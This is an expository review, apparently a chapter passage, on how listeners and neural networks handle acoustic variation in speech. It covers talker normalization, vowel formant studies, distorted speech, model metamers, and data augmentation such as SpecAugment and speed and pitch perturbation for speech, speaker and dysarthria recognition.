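*Talker Normalization* (Nusbaum and Magnuson, 1997) describes the relation between acoustic patterns and phonemes, the consonants and vowels that distinguish words, as many-to-many. A phoneme has many acoustic forms, partly because the tongue and lips start moving towards the next sound before they finish the current one. At the start of "d", for example, one resonance of the mouth rises before "ee" and falls before "oo". Conversely, one pattern can stand for several phonemes. In a 1952 experiment, listeners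 heard the same short burst of noise as "p" before "ee" or "oo" but as "k" before "ah".

Nusbaum and Magnuson regard the burst as the harder case. A program could list every pattern that listeners hear as "d", but it could not use a list to identify the burst as a "p" or a "k", because that depends on information outside the burst. Treating whole syllables as the units would solve this example, but neighbouring syllables also affect each other, so the problem would recur.

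Speaking rate can also affect which sound listeners hear. "B" and "p" differ in the delay between the lips opening and the voice starting, and *Modelling representations in speech normalization of prosodic cues* notes that listeners can judge this delay relative to how fast someone is talking.

### Two vowels from men, women and children

The resonances of the vocal tract are called formants, numbered from the lowest upwards. The first two, F1 and F2, largely determine which vowel we hear. Peterson and Barney (1952), in *Control Methods Used in a Study of the Vowels*, measured them in ten words spoken by 76 people. These are their averages for two of the words, in hertz, with two ratios calculated from them:

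| Speakers | Word | F1 | F2 | F3 | F3 ÷ F2 | F1 ÷ group's average F1 over ten vowels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | hod | 730 | 1,090 | 2,440 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Women | hod | 850 | 1,220 | 2,810 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Children | hod | 1,030 | 1,370 | 3,170 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Men | hawed | 570 | 840 | 2,410 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Women | hawed | 590 | 920 | 2,710 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Children | hawed | 680 | 1,060 | 3,180 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

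In F1 and F2, the children's "hawed" is within 7% of the men's "hod" and much further from the men's "hawed". A rule based on these two frequencies alone would often confuse the words, yet listeners identified about 95% of all the recorded words correctly. Hillenbrand, Getty and colleagues (1995), in *Acoustic characteristics of American English vowels*, repeated the study with 139 speakers and found different averages and a different amount of overlap, but listeners still nearly always heard the intended vowel.

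Listeners hear the same word when the speaker changes, but nobody can write the change in sound as a simple transformation. If speakers differed only in vocal tract length, multiplying every formant by one factor would turn a man's vowels into a woman's. In the table, however, the factor varies by vowel. For F1, it is 1.16 in "hod" and 1.04 in "hawed".

Some of the difference between men's and women's formants is also learned. In *Speaker normalization in speech perception*, Johnson compared them in 26 groups of speakers from many languages. The gap was more than twice as large in Russian as in Danish, and a model based on anatomy accounted for only 30% of the variation. Boys' and girls' formants also differ slightly before puberty, and body size does not fully explain this.

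### Fixed patterns for phonetic features

Blumstein presents a theory, developed with Kenneth Stevens, that speech contains acoustic patterns for phonetic features, such as the place where the mouth blocks the air, and that these patterns "remain invariant across speakers, phonetic contexts, and languages". The theory also holds that listeners use these patterns to recognise speech.

For consonants such as "p", "t" and "k", the proposed pattern was the shape of the sound's spectrum at the moment of release. Redford and Baese-Berk (2023), in *Acoustic Theories of Speech Perception*, object that speakers often don't release such consonants at the end of a word, yet listeners can still tell "bad" from "bag", so they must be using something else in those cases. Nusbaum and Magnuson cite a 1983 experiment by Walley and Carrell in which listeners relied on the parts of the signal that vary with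 context, not on the supposedly invariant part. This is evidence that listeners don't rely on the pattern, but the pattern could still be present in the sound.

Redford and Baese-Berk instead favour redundancy. Several imperfect cues indicate each phoneme, and listeners give more weight to the reliable ones. Japanese learners of English, for example, tend to rely on F2 to tell "r" from "l". When experimenters made F2 less reliable, the learners quickly shifted towards F3 without instruction.

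### Adjusting for the talker

In another group of theories, listeners normalise, meaning they interpret each sound relative to the person speaking. In one version, they use only the sound itself. A vowel might be recognisable by the ratios between its formants, just as a major chord is recognisable in any key. In the table, F3 ÷ F2 separates the two words for all three groups, although F1 and F2 do not.

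Johnson finds that ratios are not enough. Voice pitch has a stronger effect than F3 on which vowel people hear, so several theories include pitch in their formulas. But listeners in one study still identified 88% of whispered vowels, which have no pitch, compared with 95.5% of voiced ones.

A second version compares each vowel with the talker's other vowels, as in the last column of the table. The linguist Martin Joos suggested in 1948 that "How do you do?" gives a listener enough of a stranger's vowels to place the rest. Ladefoged and Broadbent supported this idea in 1957 by playing the same test word after different versions of an introductory sentence. Shifting the sentence's formants changed which vowel listeners heard in the test word.

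Statistical versions of this method reduce the differences between speakers as well as any known alternative. But they need measurements of many vowels from each speaker, whereas people can usually understand a stranger's first syllable.

### Remembering voices

Lachs, McMichael and Pisoni defend a "detailed encoding" view, in which listeners remember the talker's voice along with the word. In the version Johnson favours, a word is a collection of remembered examples, and listeners don't have to convert the sound into a standard form. Hearing a child's voice makes examples from similar voices more active, so the same F1 and F2 match "hawed" from a child and "hod" from a man.

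Memory experiments support part of this view. People are better at recognising that they have heard a word before when the same voice repeats it, and some effects of the earlier hearing last at least a week. But Nusbaum and Magnuson point out that the auditory system represents a sound in several ways at once, so one representation could store the voice while another process normalises it.

People who have learned a talker's voice also recognise new words from that talker better. This is hard to explain with the simplest example-based theories, because if listeners only compared sounds with stored words, the benefit should be limited to words they had already heard in that voice. Redford and Baese-Berk describe a compromise by Janet Pierrehumbert, in which stored examples support a second, abstract layer of phonemes.

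Different kinds of variation in speech affect memory differently. *Effects of stimulus variability on perception and representation* reports that when words were presented slowly, changing the talker improved recall of the first words in a list, while changing the speaking rate had no effect. Changing the loudness had no effect at any presentation speed.

What people hear can even depend on information that is not in the recording. Johnson describes an experiment by Nancy Niedzielski in which listeners from Detroit matched a speaker's vowels to artificial ones. Their matches for the same recording depended on whether Niedzielski had told them that the speaker was Canadian or American. As with the upside-down 6, a label for what the speaker said can therefore differ from a label for what the listener heard.

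### The cost of switching talkers

People recognise speech less efficiently when the talker keeps changing. In one experiment that Johnson cites, listeners misidentified 9.5% of vowels when one talker spoke the whole list and 17% when talkers were mixed. In many other experiments, mixing talkers mainly slows listeners' responses.

Nusbaum and Magnuson take this effect as evidence that normalising requires effort. In an earlier experiment by Nusbaum and Morin, people listened for target syllables while remembering either one or three two-digit numbers. The extra numbers slowed them down only when talkers were mixed. Holding more numbers in memory would not slow a fixed, automatic filter.

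Switching between voices makes words harder to recognise even when the listener knows both voices well. Magnuson (2021) found that people recognised words in noise best when a family member spoke, less well in a voice they had been trained on, and worst in a stranger's voice. But switching between two family members hindered recognition as much as switching between strangers. If the difficulty came only from working out an unfamiliar voice, it should have been smaller for family members.

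The slowdown when the talker changes may partly reflect disrupted attention. Choi and Perrachione (2019) had each new talker say a short phrase before the target word. A phrase of about 600 milliseconds reduced the slowdown more than one of about 300, and a drawn-out "aaaa" helped as much as "I owe you a" of the same length. The length of the phrase seems to matter more than the variety of its vowels, which is hard to reconcile with Joos's idea. In a later study by Choi and colleagues, phrases longer than 600 milliseconds didn't reduce the slowdown any further, although some of it remained. They suggest that attention explains the part that disappears and adjustment to the voice explains the rest.

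The evidence that listeners' expectations matter is weaker. Magnuson and Nusbaum played two sets of artificial words that differed slightly in pitch. Mixing the sets slowed listeners who expected two talkers but not those who expected one. When Luthra and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance, neither group slowed down.

All this assumes that the central task is to explain how people overcome acoustic variation, an assumption that Appelbaum (1996) rejects in *The lack of invariance problem and the goal of speech perception*. Appelbaum attributes nearly fifty years of failure mainly to the theories' shared belief that solving the invariance problem is the key to explaining speech perception, rather than to flaws in individual theories. These failures don't prove that the problem has no solution. But recordings of different speakers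 saying the same word need not share any simple acoustic property, just as photographs of mugs need not share any particular arrangement of pixels.

### Speech that survives distortion

Researchers can also approach the question from the other side, by removing parts of the sound until listeners no longer understand it. Three distortions show how little of the original sound people need:

- Sine-wave speech replaces the voice with a few pure tones that follow the formants.
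- Noise-vocoded speech keeps only the changes in loudness within a few bands of frequencies.
- Locally reversed speech cuts a recording into short segments of equal length and plays each one backwards, leaving the segments in order.

Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1981), in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues*, used three tones to imitate the sentence "Where were you a year ago?" Most people who were not told what they were listening to heard electronic noises or whistles. Many who knew to expect a sentence could write it down. The tones contain no bursts or voice pitch, so neither can be essential for understanding a sentence. Johnson adds that shifting the tones in an introductory sentence changes which vowel people hear next, as it does in ordinary speech, so listeners adjust to a "talker" even without a human voice.

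Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995), in *Speech recognition with primarily temporal cues*, made noise-vocoded speech by measuring how loudness rose and fell in each frequency band and applying the same pattern to noise. Practised listeners recognised more than 90% of the words in simple sentences with four bands, but very few with one. Davis, Johnsrude and colleagues (2005), in *Lexical information drives perceptual learning of distorted speech*, used six bands and found that new listeners understood almost nothing at first but recognised around 70% of the words after 30 sentences. The distortion was the same throughout, so this invariance depends on the listener's experience as well as on the sound.

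Listeners can understand speech that has been cut into short segments with each segment played backwards, but only if the segments are short enough. Saberi and Perrott (1999), in *Cognitive restoration of reversed speech*, reported no loss of intelligibility with segments of up to 50 milliseconds and a loss of about half at 130 milliseconds. Ueda, Nakajima and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligibility of locally time-reversed speech*, tested 117 native listeners of English, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Intelligibility declined similarly in all four languages, especially after they corrected for how fast each talker spoke. The invariance is therefore partial, and the longest segment listeners can tolerate, in milliseconds, must get shorter as speech gets faster.

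These distortions preserve the words, but such recordings are rare in ordinary life, so the distortions are clear cases of label invariance without distribution symmetry.

### Sounds that only a network recognises

The same approach works for neural networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for sounds and images that a network cannot tell from natural ones. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look identical. They made a model metamer as follows:

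1. Play a natural recording to a trained network and store the responses at one stage of its processing.
2. Start from random noise and record the network's responses at the same stage.
3. Adjust the noise in small steps to bring its responses closer to the stored ones.
4. Keep the result only if the responses match closely and the network gives it the same label as the recording.

People then tried to identify the metamers, choosing from 793 words for sounds and 16 categories for images. They could often recognise metamers from early stages. Recognition fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones (chance is about 0.1% for words and 6% for images). Many of the late metamers sounded or looked like noise, but the networks classified them as accurately as the natural examples.

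The networks had therefore learned to ignore differences that determine whether people hear a word at all. This happened in networks of several designs, trained with or without labels. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but not as easy as natural examples.

As with shuffled sentences, the training data contain almost no such examples, so training does not penalise these invariances. Because the method searches for matches starting from noise, it shows what a network can confuse but not how often it does so in use.

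Other networks mostly failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own beyond those its task requires. As with the networks compared on mirrored photographs, an invariance may come from a network's training and not from the data. Agreement between different networks is better evidence that an invariance is in the data, but networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistakes, so people still have to listen to the changed sounds.

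## Distorting recordings for speech and speaker recognition

Listeners recognise the same words in very different voices, and engineers want speech recognition software to do the same. One approach is data augmentation, which adds distorted copies of recordings to the training data. A distortion that preserves the words may still change the correct label in other tasks, because it can alter who seems to be speaking or how healthy the speaker sounds.

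### What each distortion does to the signal

Most of the common distortions imitate differences between real recordings:

- Speed perturbation plays the recording faster or slower. If x(t) is the original sound wave, the new one is x(αt). With α = 1.1, the recording becomes 9% shorter and every frequency rises by 10%, including the pitch of the voice and its formants.
- Time stretching changes the length but not the pitch. As *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) explains, software can compute the spectrum of many short frames and then rebuild the sound with the frames closer together or farther apart.
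- Pitch shifting changes the pitch but not the length. Common programs do this by speeding the recording up or slowing it down and then restoring its length, which moves the formants too.
- Vocal tract length perturbation rescales the frequencies as if the speaker's vocal tract were shorter or longer. In one version, a factor of 1.1 raises all frequencies up to 4,800 Hz by 10% and squeezes those above, so that 8,000 Hz stays in place.
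- Added noise mixes in another sound at a chosen loudness, and simulated reverberation adds the echoes of a room.

Rescaling the frequencies only roughly imitates another speaker, because the ratio between women's and men's formants varies from vowel to vowel.

Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, instead alter the spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time running across and frequency running up. Their method has three parts:

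- Time warping moves one moment of the recording earlier or later while the two ends stay fixed. If a recording has steps numbered 0 to 1,000, moving step 400 to step 440 stretches everything before it by 10% and compresses everything after it by 7%.
- Frequency masking blanks out a band of up to 27 of the 80 frequency channels.
- Time masking blanks out up to 100 consecutive steps.

They measured each part's contribution by leaving it out and retraining the network. The test recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks with an easier and a harder test set. The figures are word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The figures without augmentation come from an earlier study of the same network:

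| Training | Harder test set | Easier test set |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| Without time warping | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| Without time masking | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Without frequency masking | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| No augmentation | 13.4% | 4.7% |

Time warping had the least effect and took the most computation, so Park and colleagues recommend dropping it first when computing time is short.

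### Masking as regularisation

Time warping resembles the way people speed up and slow down within a sentence. Masking has no such counterpart in natural speech, and it can remove sound that the label depends on. If a mask covers a whole word, the training transcript still contains that word, but the network can only predict it from the context.

Masking helps at least partly by regularising the network. Park and colleagues found that a network trained with augmentation no longer fitted even the undistorted training recordings closely, so it could benefit from more capacity and longer training. Using a larger network and twice as many training steps reduced the error on the harder test set from 13.4% to 12.9% without augmentation, and from 9.2% to 7.7% with two masks of each kind.

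A second study, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets*, compared masking with simulated rooms and background noise on a large Google dataset. These are the word error rates on four of its five test sets:

| Training recordings | Search | Search with simulated noise | Telephone | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7% | 14.3% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Simulated rooms and noise | 6.6% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
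| Masked | 6.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Masked, with rooms and noise too | 6.9% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| 80% masked, 20% with rooms and noise | 6.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Masking helped on every test set, although ordinary recordings contain no blanked-out bands. When the test recordings were noisy, however, it helped much less than adding noise. The comparison on noisy searches is biased towards training with noise, because the same simulator produced the noise in the training and test recordings. Applying both distortions to every recording worked worse than masking some recordings and adding noise to others, perhaps because too little of the speech survived.

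An automated search also found that the value of masking depends on the recordings. Wang, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *G-Augment*, searched over 17 operations, including masking, noise, changes of speed and mixing in other people's speech. They also searched over the order and probability of the operations, whereas AutoAugment, the search method for images, has a fixed structure. The search worked as follows:

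1. Create 32 random policies.
2. Fine-tune a speech recogniser with each policy and measure its word error rate on held-out recordings.
3. Draw random pairs of policies and keep the better one of each pair.
4. Make small random changes to the survivors and repeat, for 2,000 trials in all.

One search took 160,000 hours of computing on Google's specialised chips. For comparison, the researchers spent the same amount on a random search over the settings of SpecAugment's masks. They tested the policies on CHiME-6, a set of noisy conversations recorded in homes, and AMI, a set of recorded meetings:

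| Policy | CHiME-6 | AMI, headset microphones | AMI, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 39.4% | 10.5% | 25.3% |
| Best masking found by random search | 40.2% | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| G-Augment | 38.5% | 9.3% | 23.3% |

Masking alone made the recogniser worse on CHiME-6. G-Augment found a policy for CHiME-6 with one time mask, no frequency masks and several operations that mix in other speech, whereas its policy for AMI contains many masks. Noise and overlapping talk already hide much of the speech in CHiME-6, which may be why hiding more did not help. G-Augment selects policies for accuracy, so it can favour a distortion even if the transcript is no longer correct.

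### Pitch and noise in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised models learn from recordings without transcripts. *Data Augmenting Contrastive Learning of Speech Representations in the Time Domain* (Kharitonov, Rivière and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to take a stretch of speech and distinguish the features of what comes next from 128 wrong candidates. The most efficient version distorts only the first stretch. The network then has to predict undistorted speech from distorted speech, which favors features that the distortion does not affect.

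They tested the features by checking whether a recording of a sound sequence such as "bet" was closer to another "bet" than to a "bit". Guessing would be wrong half the time. These error rates are averages over clear and difficult English recordings, and over comparisons within and between speakers:

| Distortion during training | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| Blanking out 50 milliseconds | 8.4% |
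| Removing a narrow band of frequencies | 8.2% |
| Reverberation | 8.1% |
| Added noise | 8.0% |
| Pitch shift | 7.3% |
| Pitch shift, noise and reverberation | 6.9% |

The two operations modelled on SpecAugment's masks had little effect, and adding the time mask to the best combination made it worse. Kharitonov and colleagues leave open whether this is due to their training method or to using raw sound waves instead of spectrograms. The most effective noise was between 80 and 240 Hz, roughly the pitch range of the human voice.

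*Wav2Vec-Aug* (Sriram, Auli and Baevski, 2022) reports similar results for wav2vec 2.0, a stronger self-supervised model, trained on 50 hours of recordings without transcripts and one hour with them. Adding noise reduced its word error rate from 36.7% to 33.4%, and shifting the pitch reduced it to 33.6%. Reverberation ranged from slightly helpful to harmful, depending on the simulated room, and changing the speed did not help. Augmentation helped less as the researchers added training recordings.

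Pitch shifting also ranked first in *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (Riaz, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of English spoken with foreign accents, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. The phoneme error rate was 13.49% with all five distortions, 13.94% without pitch shifts, 13.87% without time stretching and 13.76% without noise. When the same network was trained without one further technique, adding all five distortions reduced the error by only 0.08 points. Riaz and colleagues argue that such distortions imitate natural variation better than masking does, but they used masking in all their training, so they did not compare the two.

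### Why a pitch shift can preserve Mandarin words

Kharitonov and colleagues found that pitch shifts, noise and reverberation together improved the features for Mandarin, even though pitch distinguishes words in that language. The syllable "ma", for example, means "mother" with a high, level tone and "horse" with a tone that dips and rises. With 80 hours of training recordings, the error fell from 9.3% to 7.9% within speakers and from 9.6% to 7.8% between speakers. In French, it fell from 10.3% to 8.6% within speakers and from 12.9% to 11.1% between speakers.

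A pitch shift multiplies every frequency in the utterance by the same factor, so it moves the whole melody up or down without changing its shape. For example, raising an utterance by two semitones multiplies its frequencies by about 1.12, so a tone that rises from 100 to 150 Hz now goes from 112 to 168 Hz and still rises by half. Holding the pitch at 150 Hz throughout the syllable would instead make the tone level and could change the word. Listeners already have to cope with uniform shifts, because men, women and children produce the same tones at different pitches. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) likewise note that tones must be roughly independent of a speaker's usual pitch range, or they could not distinguish words across speakers.

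The invariance depends on shifting the pitch of the whole utterance. Shifting one syllable but not its neighbours would change its pitch relative to them, which matters for telling a high tone from a low one.

The Mandarin result provides only limited evidence about tones. Kharitonov and colleagues ranked the individual distortions only in English, and tested only the combination in French and Mandarin. Their test compares sequences that differ in the middle phoneme, and they do not report separate results for syllables that differ only in tone. The features could therefore have become better at distinguishing consonants and vowels but worse at distinguishing tones.

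### When a distorted voice counts as a new speaker

A recording played 10% faster has the same transcript, but it no longer sounds quite like the same person. Developers of speaker recognition systems therefore give speed-altered copies a new speaker label, which adds speakers to the training data. They keep the original label for copies with added noise or masking.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for Speaker Recognition*, tested how large the change has to be. They listened to altered recordings and found no noticeable distortion for factors between 0.8 and 1.2. They then trained recognisers on the original speakers plus two invented speakers for each, one slower and one faster. The error rates below are equal error rates, measured at the setting where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right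 person. VoxCeleb1 and CN-Celeb1 are collections of celebrities' speech, and CN-Celeb1 has more varied recording conditions and speaking styles:

| Speed factors for the invented speakers | VoxCeleb1 | CN-Celeb1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.46% | 11.07% |
| 0.95 and 1.05 | 2.78% | 12.17% |
| 0.90 and 1.10 | 1.76% | 10.31% |
| 0.80 and 1.20 | 1.82% | 9.33% |

With a 5% change in speed, the new speaker labels reduced accuracy, probably because the altered voice was still too similar to the original. Speaker identity therefore appears to be partly invariant to changes in speed, with a limit somewhere between 5% and 10% on these data. This estimate is indirect because it comes from recognisers' accuracy, not from asking people whether two recordings had the same speaker. Vocal tract length perturbation also reduced errors when the factors were far enough from 1, though usually by less than speed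 changes did.

Speed perturbation changes the tempo as well as the voice. *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) restored the original tempo afterwards, so that only the voice differed. The task was to extract one person's speech from a mixture of two speakers, given a separate sample of that person's voice. Systems sometimes extract the wrong speaker, and the researchers counted the outputs that were further from the target speech than the unprocessed mixture was.

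In one test with background noise, this happened for 6.8% of mixtures after training on 125 speakers and 4.9% after training on 251. Adding 125 invented speakers to the first 125 also gave 4.9%, so invented speakers were about as useful as real ones in this test.

Part of the benefit came from mixing a recording with its own altered copy. The two voices then speak the same words with the same timing, so the network can tell them apart only by voice. The copy differs from the original mainly in the feature that determines the label, like a film review that an editor has minimally revised. When You and colleagues removed mixtures in which the two voices shared the same words, original speaker or tempo, the share of failures rose from 4.9% to 6.2%.

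### Speech disorders

Training on time-stretched recordings can help a system transcribe people with speech disorders, who often speak at an unusual rate. Stretching a healthy speaker's recording does not change the words, so the transcript stays correct. If the task is to detect the disorder, however, stretching can make the label false. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025) describes a method that changes the tempo of individual sounds so that healthy speech resembles atypical speech, or the reverse. If the altered healthy speech kept the label "healthy", a detector trained on it would learn to ignore a sign of the disorder.

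*Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-Speaker Dysarthria Detection During Awake Craniotomy* (Kanthila, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of patients who stay awake during brain surgery. Surgeons want to know at once if stimulating part of the brain causes dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles of speech. The dataset had only 885 dysarthric clips, each three seconds long, from 11 patients. The researchers shifted the pitch of recordings by up to two semitones, which they considered small enough to preserve the label. They rejected converting one voice into another because this could remove the signs of dysarthria.

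They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random dysarthric clip above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. On new patients, pitch shifting raised one network's score from 0.56 to 0.61 but lowered a tree-based classifier's score from 0.64 to 0.59. On patients who were also in the training data, the same network's score fell from 0.58 to 0.47. None of the classifiers improved in both settings. With so few patients, scores on new patients typically varied by about 0.04 between test groups, so the results don't show whether the shifts preserved the label.

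The patient's identity could be a spurious feature in these data. Dysarthric clips made up 5% of one patient's recordings and 49% of another's, so a classifier could partly predict the label by recognising the voice. Patients also differ in how they normally speak, so a slow rate may be a warning sign in one person and ordinary in another. Kanthila and colleagues therefore measured many of the acoustic features relative to the patient's own normal speech.

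Speech enhancement removes noise from a recording, so the correct output is the clean recording. Raising the speaker's pitch also raises the pitch of the correct output, so the task calls for equivariance to pitch, not invariance. *Data Augmentation for Pathological Speech Enhancement* (Hou, Hermann and Kodrasi, 2026) tested two enhancement models on Spanish speakers with Parkinson's disease. Pitch shifting harmed one model and slightly helped the other, and time stretching did the opposite. The training pairs were equally correct for both models, so false labels cannot explain the harm. Making new mixtures of the same clean speech with noise helped most.

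Performance fell when the researchers added an equal amount of synthetic speech modelled on the patients' voices to the real speech. They suspect the speech generators, which were trained on healthy speakers, did not reproduce the patients' way of speaking.

### Do speech models separate the speaker from the words?

Self-supervised models represent each short piece of a recording as a list of numbers. Information about the speaker and about the phonemes could be mixed together in this list or lie in separate directions. Gubian and colleagues studied wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, which produce 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds. They compared the directions as follows:

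1. Average the lists for each phoneme, and find the main directions in which these averages differ.
2. Do the same for speakers and for tones.
3. Remove the speaker directions and measure how much of the variation between phonemes remains. If all of it remains, the two sets of directions are at right angles.

The speaker and phoneme directions were nearly perpendicular in all four models, even when the recordings were in a language the model had not been trained on. Tone and speaker were less clearly separate, plausibly because pitch carries information about both. Tone and phoneme were most separate in Mandarin, where they also vary most independently of each other, and least separate in Thai, where they vary least independently. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that models encode independently varying features in separate directions. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context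 via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) suggests that such separation may be a general principle of these models.

The models separate information about the speaker from other information, but they are not invariant to the speaker. A simple classifier can identify the speaker from the models' features, most accurately in the early layers. To make the features invariant, an engineer would have to delete the directions that encode the speaker, which works only if those directions contain all the information about the speaker.

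Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested this on HuBERT, another self-supervised speech model. They used several methods to estimate the directions for a property, deleted those directions, and checked whether a classifier could still detect the property. Many of the methods found compact sets of directions that contained the phoneme information and little about the speaker. None found directions that contained the speaker information when the test recordings came from new speakers. One method, LEACE, guarantees that no simple classifier can detect the property in the data used to find the directions, but some information remained detectable in new data.

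The speaker directions may not be unique. In a text model, Naowarat and colleagues found two different sets of directions that each preserved all the information about a person's gender, and deleting one set left much of that information in place. So even if one estimated set of speaker directions is at right angles to a set of phoneme directions, deleting the speaker directions may not make a recogniser ignore an unfamiliar voice.
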